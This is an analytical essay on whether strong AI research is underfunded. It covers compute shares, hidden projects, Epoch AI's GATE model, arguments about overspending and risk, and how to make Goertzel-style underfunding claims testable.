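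OpenAI therefore had between 11% and 15% of the computing in operation, depending on the delay. The five labs together had 38% if 16 million units were running and 51% if 12 million were. Epoch AI thinks their combined share was probably under half. With the three-month delay, 9.9 million units were running outside the five labs, enough for more than five companies the size of OpenAI.

Outsiders know roughly how some of the remainder is used. Google had about 4 million units running, and DeepMind used well under half of them. The rest served Google's cloud customers and its own products, such as content recommendation systems. Meta uses a large part of its chips to choose what people see on Facebook and Instagram. Cloud companies run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers, which may take another 0.7 million units. Smaller developers of language models also use some of the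 remainder, as do developers of AI for images, biology and robotics.

Since 2022, about 10% of the world's AI compute has ended up in China and 72% in the United States, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which draws on customs records. Export controls have led some traders to hide shipments to China, but customs records still show signs of them. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total, but the true number could be from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

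These uses overlap. Anthropic rents some of Google's chips, for example, so subtracting every use from the total would count some chips twice. Together, the uses could account for half or more of the 9.9 million units. That would still leave several million whose use outsiders can't identify, though most are probably doing ordinary commercial work.

A secret project as large as OpenAI would need 18% of the remainder. That is arithmetically possible, but the project would have to be one of the world's largest buyers or renters of chips. A smaller project is much harder to rule out. One with 100,000 units would need only 1% of the remainder and would cost about $1.8 billion a year if each unit rented for $2 an hour. OpenAI had only about 103,000 units at the end of 2023, the year it released GPT-4. That was 6% of what it had by 2025, so a hidden lab of this size would need unusually good ideas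 to keep up with the leaders.

The share of computing power outside the leading labs is likely to shrink. OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in 2025, while the world's roughly tripled. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic together started with 20% of the world's computing power and kept up that pace, they would have about 40% after two and a half years. But the number of chips outside the leading labs would still grow, so a hidden project of a fixed size would become harder to rule out.

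### Electricity, buildings and staff

Electricity provides another check. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had a capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that each H100-equivalent needed about 1,900 watts in 2023 and 1,100 watts in 2025, because newer chips do more work with the same power. Applying the 2023 ratio to the 2025 capacity would give about 1 million H100-equivalents, whereas Epoch AI estimates 1.7 million. If the 1.9 gigawatts includes cooling and other equipment as well as the computers, Epoch AI's estimate would be up to 30% lower.

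Despite this uncertainty, electricity use can help reveal the largest projects. A million H100-equivalents at the 2025 ratio would need about 1.1 gigawatts, enough for more than 850,000 American homes. One or more sites drawing that much would need large power connections and cooling systems, which satellite images can show.

Images are less useful for showing what happens inside the building. Wang reports that many Chinese data centres have stood idle or run at only 20% to 30% of capacity since the boom of 2023, so an estimate of research based on the size of the buildings would include a lot of computing that never took place. Even a busy data centre looks much the same whether its chips are training a new model or recommending videos.

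Outsiders can also track the researchers. If several hundred well-known AI scientists left their labs and stopped appearing at conferences, their colleagues would notice. The labs' hiring is already very public. When Meta recruited top researchers in 2025, people outside the company learned about the enormous pay offers and even that Mark Zuckerberg had hand-delivered soup to some of them. Tracking is much less useful for students and engineers who have never published, since few people would notice their absence.

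### Small projects leave few traces

All of these checks work best on large projects. Suppose ten researchers cost $500,000 each a year and rent 100 chips at $2 an hour. Their project costs about $6.8 million a year and uses around one in 160,000 of the chips running at the end of 2025, which is too small a share to show up in any estimate of world chip sales or electricity use. A thousand such projects would cost $6.8 billion a year, less than Anthropic spent on compute in the third quarter of 2026. Small hidden projects are therefore unlikely to change the total much.

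Small projects could still matter a great deal to a forecast. Three people trained AlexNet on two gaming cards, and the paper that introduced the transformer had eight authors. DeepMind was a little-known startup when its first investors backed it. If strong AI depends mainly on a new idea, the project that produces that idea may have cost too little to show up in any of these figures.

### What does it mean to find nothing?

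Secret spending makes it harder to show that strong AI research is underfunded. Suppose a critic believes that the research needs $50 billion a year and can find only $30 billion in spending. The critic is right only if hidden spending is less than $20 billion. The chip figures can't rule out a hidden $20 billion, because renting the remaining 9.9 million units at $2 an hour would cost $173 billion a year, and $20 billion would rent about 12% of them. Hidden spending on that scale seems unlikely, but the critic would have to argue this from what is known about governments and chip buyers.

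People who say that large sums go to strong AI in secret have the opposite problem, because nobody can refute them simply by searching and finding nothing. How much an unsuccessful search proves depends on how likely it was to succeed. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a large secret project exists, and that a search would find it nine times out of ten. If the search finds nothing, the chance falls to

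(0.5 × 0.1) ÷ (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5) = 9%

For a small project that the search would find only one time in ten, the same calculation gives 47%. The search has hardly changed the probability, so someone who already thought the project existed can reasonably still think so.

The claim that research is hidden is easier to test if it includes an amount. A prediction that China's government would soon spend $70 billion a year on AI research was hard to reconcile with the published size of its research budget. The same comparison would not have ruled out a secret extra $1 billion.

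## Too little compared with what?

Calling strong AI research underfunded requires a standard of sufficiency, the T in S(R) < T, even if all spending on it is known, including secret budgets. Critics use four standards: what other fields receive, what would repay investors, what would be best for society, and what would bring strong AI by a given date. Politicians sometimes announce a target, as the EU did with its €20 billion, but missing such a target proves little unless the people who set it can explain why they chose that amount.

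### What other fields receive

Comparing funding between fields requires totals that count the same things, and these are hard to find. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending on R&D compute at a rate of roughly $20 billion a year. That is about a third of the $62 billion that China's central government planned to spend that year on all of science and technology, which makes one AI company look very well funded. It is also about 3% of the nearly $700 billion that the biggest cloud companies expected to spend on AI in 2026, which makes research look like a small part of the business. Neither comparison counts the same things on both sides, because the Chinese budget pays for salaries as well as equipment, and the cloud companies' total is mostly for buildings and chips that will last for years.

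Trends depend less on which field the critic picks for comparison. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025) compares the revenue of Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, with all American investment in computer equipment. Nvidia's revenue equaled 1% of that investment in 2001, 3% in 2010 and 18% in 2022. These aren't true shares, because Nvidia also sells to gamers and customers abroad, but AI was very probably gaining on other uses of computers. Someone who thinks AI deserves half of all computing money can still call 18% too little.

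Goertzel's complaint about predictive coding compares its funding with that of transformers, another approach within AI. Even if predictive coding gets a thousandth of what transformers get, that ratio alone doesn't establish a shortage. He needs to show that another dollar would achieve more if it went to predictive coding than if it went to transformers.

### What would repay investors

By the investors' standard, T is the level of spending at which the last dollar earns just enough to be worth risking. Calculating T requires estimates of future revenue, the research's chance of success, how soon rivals will catch up, and what investors could earn elsewhere.

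Suppose Larkspur considers a $10 billion research project with a 20% chance of success. Success would bring in $60 billion after running costs, so the expected income is $12 billion and the project is worth doing. Now suppose that rivals would copy the result within months and halve Larkspur's profit. The expected income falls to $6 billion, and Larkspur drops the project. Its customers would have kept the other $30 billion through lower prices, so the project was still worth an expected $12 billion to Larkspur and its customers combined.

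A field can therefore have all the money that investors could profitably put into it and still have too little for society's purposes.

### Why economists expect too little research

The economist Kenneth Arrow explained in 1962 why markets tend to underfund research. Research is risky, and inventors keep only part of the benefit because other people can use their ideas. Ideas are also hard to sell, because a buyer can't judge what an idea is worth without learning it, and then has little reason to pay for it.

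In 1998 Charles Jones and John Williams estimated that the best level of research spending in the United States was at least two to four times the actual level. They took 30% a year as a cautious figure for society's return on research and divided it by the 7% to 14% that investors might require, which gives a ratio of about two to four.

This estimate covers research of every kind, so it can't simply be applied to AI. Ideas spread quickly between AI labs, which suggests that each lab keeps a small part of the benefit of its research and spends too little on it. However, several labs are working on very similar models, and some must be paying to discover the same things. A lab may also earn much of its profit by taking customers from a rival, which benefits the lab more than it benefits society. Both effects can make companies spend too much.

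In a 2000 paper, Jones and Williams added duplicated work and lost customers to their model. They still found that an economy usually does too little research, except when duplication is severe and interest rates are high. Duplication among the leading AI labs may well be severe, though nobody outside them can measure it.

### How GATE arrives at $25 trillion

Epoch AI's GATE model, from March 2025, is an unusually explicit attempt to calculate the best level of AI investment for society. Epoch AI describes the model's core as a feedback loop.

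1. Each year the world divides its output between consumption, computing hardware, research on hardware, research on software, and ordinary capital such as factories.
2. Spending on hardware buys chips, while research makes later chips cheaper and all software more efficient. The model combines these in one quantity, "effective compute", which is the number of operations adjusted for how well the software uses them.
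3. Some of the effective compute goes into training, which increases the share of the economy's tasks that AI can do. The rest runs "digital workers" that do those tasks.
4. The digital workers raise output, which leaves more to invest in the following year.

An imaginary planner controls the whole economy and makes all these choices. According to *GATE*, the planner maximises the wellbeing of a typical household over all future time:

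the integral over t of e^(−(β − g)t) × (c^(1−η) − 1) ÷ (1 − η)

Here c is consumption per person at time t, g is the growth rate of the population, and β is the rate at which the planner discounts the future. The parameter η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. A planner with a high β or a high η will give up less consumption today for a much richer future.

Tasks that AI can't yet do hold the economy back. If T(i) is the amount of work done on task i, the model combines all tasks into a single labour input:

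labour = (the average of T(i)^ρ over all tasks)^(1/ρ)

The default value of ρ is −0.65, so plenty of one task can't easily make up for a shortage of another. Suppose AI provides unlimited workers for half of all tasks. If people stay in their old jobs, the labour input rises to only about 2.9 times its original level, because the other half of the work becomes a bottleneck. If everyone moves to the tasks AI can't do, it rises to about 5.8 times. Even with these bottlenecks, *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that the simulated economy can grow by more than 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of tasks.

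With the default settings, the planner's best choice for 2025 is to invest $25 trillion in AI, or 24% of world output. Potlogea and Ho explain this figure by the value of human work. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and AI that could do every task would take over much of what they do. If $25 trillion brought full automation forward by one year, and that extra year were worth $50 trillion, the investment would return twice its cost. But at a discount rate of 5%, $50 trillion received in twenty years is worth only about $19 trillion now, which is less than the investment.

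The $25 trillion includes chip factories, data centres and chips, so the right comparison is with total AI investment, not just research spending. Epoch AI put capital expenditure alone at close to $1 trillion a year in 2026.

### Do the add-ons explain the gap?

Epoch AI built optional add-ons to make the model less extreme. One of them, an "R&D wedge" called ξ, represents Arrow's problem by having the planner treat each dollar of research as only 1/ξ of a dollar. When Potlogea and Ho set ξ to 10, the total for the first year barely changed.

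In the second add-on, the planner thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will never be able to do more than 30% of tasks. With both add-ons, first-year investment falls from 24% of world output to about 15%, which is still around $16 trillion. A third add-on prevents workers from changing tasks when AI takes over their old ones. With all three, the simulated economy still grows by 12% a year when AI has automated 40% of tasks.

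The small effect of the wedge is a problem for anyone who wants to use GATE to show that markets underfund AI. Arrow's argument is the standard reason why companies spend less than society would like, but it explains hardly any of the gap in this model. This is probably because the wedge applies only to research, while most of the planner's money may go to hardware, whose owners can charge for its use. If so, investors who knew what the planner is assumed to know would spend nearly as much for profit, and it is puzzling that real investors don't.

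Potlogea and Ho are puzzled too. They suggest that investors may expect regulation or heavy taxes on AI profits, or may doubt that AI can cheaply do physical work. Investors may also dislike bets with unknown odds, assume that the future will resemble the past, or follow the crowd. The model may also be wrong in ways that investors can see. Potlogea and Ho couldn't tell which explanation mattered most.

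There are good reasons to doubt the model. It assumes that AI will eventually be able to do every task if it has enough compute, and that software can replace workers without robots or other equipment. In its announcement of *GATE*, Epoch AI attributed an "unrealistic" early result, in which AI immediately received 20% of world output, to such limitations. The announcement also points out that including progress in other technologies, which GATE leaves out, would make growth even faster. Under the default settings, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. The hope of very fast growth justifies the $25 trillion, so a reader who rejects the 23% figure has little reason to accept the $25 trillion.

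A defender could reply that GATE calculates what a planner ought to do, so low actual spending doesn't refute it. Potlogea and Ho treat the result as at least some evidence that investment is too low. That seems reasonable as long as nobody uses $25 trillion as T. Epoch AI describes the outputs as conditional on the model's assumptions. It also advises users to check surprising results by changing the settings slightly, because the program that searches for the best plan sometimes makes errors.

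### The case that spending is already too high

The objective of GATE's planner includes only consumption, so the calculation leaves out accidents, misuse and loss of control over AI. Potlogea and Ho acknowledge that harms to people outside the industry would count against more investment.

Suppose a Larkspur project costs $10 billion and earns the company $12 billion, so Larkspur goes ahead. The project also gives other people $6 billion in benefits but raises the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by one percentage point. The expected harm is $10 billion, which makes the world $2 billion worse off overall. If the project raised the chance by only half a point, the world would be $3 billion better off. No one can estimate the risk of an AI disaster to within half a percentage point, so we may not be able to tell from the social standard whether spending should rise or fall.

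Some people are nevertheless confident of the direction. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026), Larsen, Lifland and Westover call it urgent to slow AI down because methods of controlling and securing it are inadequate and society isn't ready for AI that improves itself. People at the companies doing the spending have related worries. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that labs agree on limits to how capable their models can become until they are better at understanding and monitoring them. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, his counterpart at Anthropic, welcomed the idea and wrote that AI must not improve itself without human oversight.

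Pachocki and Kaplan want limits on what models can do, but a lab could stay within an agreed limit and still spend just as much as before on monitoring its models. The argument from harm therefore works best against particular uses of the money. Someone who accepts it can consistently say that Larkspur spends too much on making its models more capable and too little on making them safe.

Supporters of higher spending can reply that if AI would cure diseases or make poor countries richer, delaying it harms everyone who has to wait. Holding back one kind of spending may also push the money elsewhere. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports Anthropic's concern that limiting the first stage of training would encourage labs to get more out of later stages, which have safety problems of their own. Larsen and colleagues worry that somebody could steal the discoveries labs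 make but don't use during a slowdown, or that a lab could apply them all at once when the limit ended. They support a limit anyway, because they expect the benefits of the extra time to outweigh the drawbacks of the later catch-up.

The other argument that spending is too high is that investors may never get their money back. Mocle and Ticong warned of this in 2025. By the investors' standard, a bad investment is overspending whoever funds it, but borrowing spreads the losses. Suppose Larkspur builds a $38 billion data centre with $8 billion from its shareholders and $30 billion of debt. If demand is lower than expected and the data centre turns out to be worth $20 billion, the shareholders lose $8 billion and the lenders lose $10 billion. The lenders may then have to cut lending to businesses unrelated to AI. The Bank of England warned in both 2025 and 2026 about the financial risks of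 AI investment.

Potlogea and Ho respond to talk of a bubble by arguing that investors have been too cautious if AI's eventual value is anywhere near what GATE implies. Customers are also paying for some of what the industry builds. Anthropic's revenue, for example, covered 96% of its expenses in the first nine months of 2026. But even if AI proves to be worth trillions, the people who paid for its first data centres could go bankrupt, because chips wear out or become obsolete within years and competition may pass most of the gains to customers.

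A glut of data centres also wouldn't show that research has too much money. Lenders prefer financing buildings and chips to financing unfinished ideas, such as one for replacing the transformer, because they can seize physical assets if the borrower defaults.

### How well does money predict progress?

Anyone who says how much it would cost to get strong AI by 2035 needs to know how spending turns into progress.

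Douglas and Verstyuk tested a simple relationship on data covering about five decades:

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

Y is a measure of AI output, such as papers, patents or scores on standard tests. K is the computing power available in the United States, L is the number of computer scientists and systems analysts working there, and A is a constant that sets the scale. Douglas and Verstyuk estimated α from staff pay at American research firms, which makes up about 80% of the value those firms add. By a standard economic argument, the exponent is therefore 0.8 for people and 0.2 for compute.

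With these exponents, doubling the compute raises output by only 15%, so it takes five doublings of compute to double output. Computing power doubled about every two years, so output would double in about ten years, as the numbers of AI papers and patents did. Scores on AI tests rose faster, doubling every two and a half to three years. Douglas and Verstyuk suspect that AI's share of all computing grew in recent years, but they had no direct figures and assumed a constant share.

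Nearly all the growth in computing power came from falling prices, because spending rose much more slowly. A laboratory with a fixed budget could buy about 32 times as much computing after ten years. For most of AI's history, then, a forecaster who looked only at spending would have missed the main change, which was how much computing each dollar bought.

Douglas and Verstyuk also report that the "AI winters" of 1974–1980 and 1987–2000, when funding fell, don't stand out in their results. This seems to count against the claim that strong AI is late because nobody paid for it. But their data before 2000 have only one point per decade, so a six-year winter could fall almost entirely between two points. Their inputs also cover all of computing, which kept growing while AI budgets shrank.

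The exponents may also be wrong for today's labs. MiniMax spent only 15% of its total spending on staff and Z.ai 23%, so the same reasoning, applied loosely, would put the exponent for compute closer to 0.8 than 0.2.

| Change | Output if compute's exponent is 0.2 | Output if it is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the compute | up 15% | up 74% |
| Twice the researchers | up 74% | up 15% |
| Twice as much of both | up 100% | up 100% |
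| Compute needed to double output, with the same researchers | 32 times as much | 2.4 times as much |

If Larkspur now spends $1 billion a year on compute and needs to double its output to reach strong AI on time, T is either $32 billion or $2.4 billion. Knowing its current spending exactly wouldn't help us choose between them.

OpenAI's record of its pretraining loss, which Pachocki published in November 2026, gives a closer look at progress inside one lab. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next piece of a text, and loss measures how badly it predicts. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct piece. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91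 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a later model that began producing major mathematical results. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40%, and 47% for the correct next piece.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, analyses the 13 models in the record. It finds that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

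OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. Yet Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Anyone judging the return on OpenAI's spending by loss at the end of 2025 would have thought it very poor.

OpenAI's models improved a great deal in those years, mostly through later stages of training, whose gains pretraining loss does not measure. GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but Lorica gives them capability scores of 127 and 149 and attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning.

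In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw argues that the sudden improvement in 2026 came after OpenAI fixed a problem that had kept larger pretraining runs from working for two years, then quickly applied the research and computing power it had accumulated in that time. If so, much of the progress of 2026 came from money OpenAI had spent earlier, and comparing each year's spending with the same year's progress would be misleading. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is a product of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that the test text was small and that OpenAI changed the way it divides text into pieces between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may have affected the scores.

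The record also gives dates but not costs. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute in place of dates, which would show how much improvement each increase in compute produced.

Other evidence suggests that training a model to a given level of performance takes much less compute than it used to. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using combinations of publicly known methods and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. The combined gain is about 44-fold, so a training run that needed $44 million of computing in 2019 would need about $1 million with 2025 methods, even at the same chip prices. Patel and Han's models were tiny by the standards of frontier labs, and the gains could be larger or smaller at full scale.

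Someone who could forecast loss perfectly would still have to guess what the models could do, including whether they would be strong AI. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.7. Loss would take about five months to fall from 0.76 to 0.69 at the rate Cotra and colleagues found for 2026, and more than three years at the earlier rate.

Google DeepMind's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) credited the model's above-trend score to more compute and organisational investment. This is some evidence that money buys progress, but DeepMind didn't build a version with less compute for comparison. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said a month later that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, was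 a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities.

Both accounts could be true, since a lab with more compute can also run more AI assistants. But they have different consequences for T. If progress comes mainly from buying more compute, the cost of past models is a fair guide to the cost of the next ones. If AI is making research cheaper, a budget that is too small today to produce strong AI by 2035 may be large enough a year from now.

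## Why are claims of underfunding so hard to prove wrong?

A claim that strong AI will arrive by a given year if researchers get enough money is hard to test, even after that year has passed. Ben Goertzel has made such forecasts since at least 2006. Several of his dates have passed, and people still disagree about whether he was wrong.

### Forecasts with an "if"

In 2006 Goertzel gave a talk called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity", meaning the point at which AI far exceeds human intelligence. The New Atlantis (2009) reported from a later talk that seven years now remained, and that the original ten had come with the caveat "if we really tried". That year he also said that sufficient funding would give an 80% chance of true AI within a decade. In 2013 he called funding for AGI projects "very meager" and expected human-level AI by 2025 unless such projects failed to get enough money.

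By 2020 Ben Goertzel was heading the SingularityNET Foundation and trying to raise money for a project called TrueAGI. Mind Matters' *Are We on the Cusp of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)?* quotes him telling *Forbes* that his company could "fairly likely get to human-level AGI in 5-7 years" if the project got "reasonable funding". That would be between 2025 and 2027.

Nobody had built human-level AI by 2016 or 2019. The 2025 date is closer, but GPT-5, released that year, scored only 57% on the test of AGI by Hendrycks and colleagues, so by that measure nobody had built it by then either.

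None of this refutes the forecasts, because each is conditional. In the notation used earlier, Goertzel claims that if S(R) reaches T, strong AI will follow by a certain date. He would be proved wrong only if spending reached T and strong AI still didn't arrive by then. He never said how much money T is, so a supporter can explain any missed date by saying that funding fell short. The supporter may even cite the missed date as proof of the shortage, which is circular.

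Some arithmetic shows how much protection this gives. Suppose that in 2009 a reader thought Goertzel and a sceptic equally likely to be right. Goertzel put the chance of true AI by 2019 at 80% with sufficient funding, and the sceptic put it at 5% whatever the funding. If everyone agrees that the funding was sufficient, the failure of true AI to appear cuts the probability that Goertzel was right from 50% to

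(0.5 × 0.2) ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 17%

Now suppose the reader thinks there was only a 30% chance that funding was sufficient, and that without sufficient funding Goertzel would have agreed with the sceptic's 5%. The same failure then leaves the reader at 43%, so he has learned very little from ten years of waiting.

Goertzel co-wrote a survey that asked AI experts when several milestones would be reached "without massive additional funding", and h+ Magazine (2010) published the highlights. Most of the experts were optimistic that AGI would come fairly quickly. This is a better way to ask the question, because a forecast that assumes ordinary budgets can be tested without waiting for a generous funder. Massive additional funding has since arrived, so an early AGI would no longer show that the experts were right, though a late one would still count against them unless the extra money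 had slowed research down.

### Did the 2013 claim miss DeepMind?

The words "very meager" describe funding at the time, so they are easier to check than the forecast. DeepMind, founded in 2010, is the obvious company to check them against.

Few outsiders knew much about DeepMind. Business Insider's *What You Need To Know About The Stealth Startup Google Dropped* described its website as "scant", though the site mentioned "powerful general-purpose learning algorithms". *Google to buy artificial intelligence company DeepMind* (Oreskovic and Roumeliotis, 2014) gave its founding year as 2012, more than a year after the company had first issued shares to investors.

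Nobody seems to have published a figure for what DeepMind had raised by mid-2013. ETCentric's *Deep Learning* quotes a January 2014 report in which "one source" put DeepMind's funding at more than $50 million. Business Insider compared a similar figure with company data showing only $23 million in cash. The two figures could both be right, because a company's cash doesn't include funding it has already spent.

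Companies House's *Filing history for DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED* shows that the latest accounts available in January 2014 ran to December 2012, so the $23 million was probably DeepMind's balance at the end of that year. The company issued more shares in March, April, June and December 2013. If nearly all its cash came from investors, it had raised at least $23 million by the end of 2012, and probably between that and a little over $50 million by the middle of 2013.

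Goertzel could not have found this in DeepMind's accounts, because the company didn't file its 2012 accounts until October 2013, and the latest set before that covered the year to September 2011. The forms for new shares appeared sooner, usually about a month after each issue. Companies House lists at least ten issues between December 2010 and June 2013. British companies must state on these forms how much buyers paid, so a determined outsider could have added up most of the money.

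Including DeepMind would probably not have changed Goertzel's verdict. Spread over three years, $50 million is about $17 million a year, less than 3% of what the US National Science Foundation alone spent on computer science in 2011. "Very meager" was fair with or without DeepMind if he thought AGI deserved as much funding as a major branch of computer science, but DeepMind alone might have been enough if he would have been satisfied with $15 million a year.

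Whether brain simulation counts as AGI research affects the total more. In January 2013 the European Commission chose to fund the Human Brain Project, which GCRI later counted as an AGI project. At roughly $100 million a year, it was about six times the size of DeepMind. A critic who accepts GCRI's rule would find it much harder to defend the claim that funding was "very meager". Under a rule based on stated aims, the project would probably not count.

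DeepMind's history gives Goertzel some support, because even one of the best-funded AGI startups of 2013 was short of money. According to *Book review*, a LessWrong post about Sebastian Mallaby's history of the company, DeepMind had adequate funding in 2010 but gradually ran into constraints that led to its sale. Peter Thiel, an early backer, had stopped investing by late 2012 because he thought the company had become too expensive and too mainstream. Hassabis disliked raising money, and he chose Google over a higher offer from Facebook mainly because Google credibly promised enough computing power.

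Google confirmed in January 2014 that it had bought DeepMind, but did not confirm the price. Oreskovic and Roumeliotis cite a report of $400 million, while *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board* (Efrati, 2014) gives a figure of more than $500 million. Either amount is at least several times what investors had put in. The price doesn't belong in a total for AGI research, because the money went to DeepMind's shareholders. The research benefited from the computers and budgets that Google provided afterwards.

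### Investors who said that investors would not pay

In 2018 a panel of investors made a claim that left much less room to explain away contrary evidence. Futurism's *If We Ever Want Artificial General Intelligence, Governments Need To Invest* reported their view that private industry would not pay for AGI, so governments would have to. The article is undated but says the conference took place "last week". GoodAI's *How far we are from AGI?* (2018) dates the conference to 22–25 August 2018, so the article appeared at the end of that month or very soon after.

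The panelists based their claim on how long investors will wait. Venture capitalists want a profit within five to ten years, and the panel thought AGI was further off than that. Marian Gazdik of Startup Grind Europe said that investors only pay "when they see the end of the tunnel". Another panelist, Jakub Kotowski, thought the wait was too long even for companies like Google and IBM. Governments could wait longer, and once they had paid for some promising results, private investors could take over the best ones.

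Google had by then owned DeepMind for more than four years, and GoodAI's *HLAI Conference* lists DeepMind among the companies represented at the event.

Private investors have since put heavy funding into companies that say they are building AGI. In 2025, SoftBank led a $40 billion funding round for OpenAI (Garfinkle, 2025), about 800 times the $50 million that DeepMind had reportedly raised before its sale. If a company's stated aim determines whether its work counts as strong AI research, the panel was wrong about who would fund it.

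The panelists may have been right about investors' patience, but they missed that a company could sell products while working toward AGI. An investor in Anthropic or OpenAI doesn't have to wait for strong AI to see revenue, because customers already pay for chatbots and coding tools.

A defender of the panel could say that the $40 billion paid for language-model products and not for AGI, or that publicly funded universities had made the early discoveries and trained many of the researchers. The second defence has some merit, but governments were funding that work long before 2018, so it doesn't support the panel's demand for a new government effort. Futurism also predicted that tech companies would be unable to reach AGI until some government made it a priority, and that prediction is still unresolved.

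The claims differ a good deal in how far anyone can score them.

| Claim | What counts as funding | Standard | Can it be scored? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009: 80% chance of true AI in a decade | Not stated | "Sufficient" funding | No, since nobody can say whether the condition held |
| 2013: funding is "very meager" | AGI projects, with no list | Not stated | Partly; fair beside computer science as a whole, if brain simulation is left out |
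| 2013: human-level AI by 2025 | AGI projects, with no list | "Enough" money | No, although the date has passed |
| 2018: private industry won't pay for AGI | Private money for AGI | Investors' returns within ten years | Yes, and it was wrong if stated aims decide |
| 2020: human-level AGI in 5–7 years | Money for TrueAGI | "Reasonable" funding | Not before 2027, and then only with an amount |

### Changing the count after the money arrives

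A supporter of the 2013 forecast now has to explain why tens of billions of dollars were not enough. The easiest explanation is that the money went to the wrong projects. Goertzel said something close to this in 2020, when he told *Forbes* that companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind were using up resources on "intellectual dead ends". If spending on dead ends doesn't count, AGI research can still be called underfunded however much those companies spend.

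This may not be an excuse, since Goertzel may have had projects like his own in mind all along. The New Atlantis described him in 2009 as wanting to combine several routes to AGI. There is also real disagreement about whether language models lead to AGI. But "AGI projects" in 2013 could mean either every group aiming at AGI or only the groups with the right method, and his readers could not tell which he meant.

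One way to tell a clarification from an excuse is to ask what the claimant would have said before the funding arrived. If Goertzel would have put DeepMind on a list of AGI projects in 2013, then he has changed his criteria if he leaves it out later. A published list from that year would settle whether he had. Without one, his critics will suspect that he changed them, and he can honestly deny it.

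The rule can also change in the other direction. Suppose strong AI arrives in 2030, mostly through language models. Someone who had called them a dead end could then count the money spent on them as funding for strong AI, and claim to have been right that generous funding would produce it.

Secret research gives both sides another way to defend their position. The Next Web (2019) argued for more spending on AI research and mentioned government and institutional projects "that we may or may not ever know about". One reader could take such projects as a reason to spend more, in case a rival is ahead, and another as a reason to spend less, since the research may already have plenty of money. If strong AI doesn't arrive by a predicted date, a supporter can say the secret projects were too small to matter, while a sceptic can say they were large and failed.

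### What a claimant's interest tells us

Many people who call strong AI underfunded would benefit if others believed them. Goertzel wanted money for TrueAGI. Some of the investors in Prague suggested that governments give public money to private managers like themselves, and Futurism advised its readers to be skeptical of the suggestion.

A person's financial interest in claiming that a field is underfunded is not a sign that the claim is false. People who sincerely believe that a promising field is short of money will often start a company in it and ask for funds, and people who merely want the funds will make the same claim. Hassabis had every reason to tell investors in 2013 that DeepMind needed more money, and DeepMind did need it.

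A claim that a field is underfunded is less informative when it comes from someone who would benefit from more funding. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 40% chance that a field is underfunded. A disinterested expert would call it underfunded 80% of the time if it were and 20% of the time if it weren't, so hearing the expert say so raises the reader's estimate to 73%. A founder looking for money would say it 95% of the time in either case, so the founder's claim is no evidence either way and the estimate stays at 40%.

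The reader therefore has to look for evidence that doesn't depend on the founder's word, such as financial accounts, the number of researchers, or good projects that were refused funding. Founders can often supply this evidence. Goertzel, for example, presumably knows how much TrueAGI has raised and what it could not afford to do.

### How to make the claim checkable

A person who calls strong AI research underfunded should state five things before the results are in:

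- the counting rule, including how it treats borderline projects
- the period in which the spending takes place
- the source of the figures, and what to do when there are none
- the standard of sufficiency, as an amount or a ratio
- the result that would show the claim to be wrong

Some claims already include some of the details needed to test them. GATE's recommendation to invest $25 trillion in 2025, for instance, gives critics an amount and a year to dispute.

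Goertzel's 2013 statement describes current funding and also makes a forecast, so it needs two versions. The amounts below are illustrations, because he gave no figures.

| | Current funding | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Counting rule | Research pay and computing at organisations that publicly say they are trying to build AGI; no brain simulation | The same |
| Period | July 2012 to June 2013 | July 2013 to December 2024 |
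| Source of figures | Company accounts, or the organisations' own statements where they publish none | Company accounts, or estimates by an outside group where there are none |
| Standard | $100 million in the year | $5 billion in total |
| Claim | Spending was below the standard | If spending reaches the standard, human-level AI will exist by the end of 2025 |
| Refuted if | Spending was $100 million or more | Spending reaches $5 billion, but at the end of 2025 no AI can do an ordinary employee's work for a month in 90 of 100 office jobs picked at random |

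The version about current funding would probably hold up. DeepMind was spending perhaps $17 million a year, so the claim would be false only if all the other projects together spent more than $80 million. Most of the AGI projects that GCRI found a few years later were very small.

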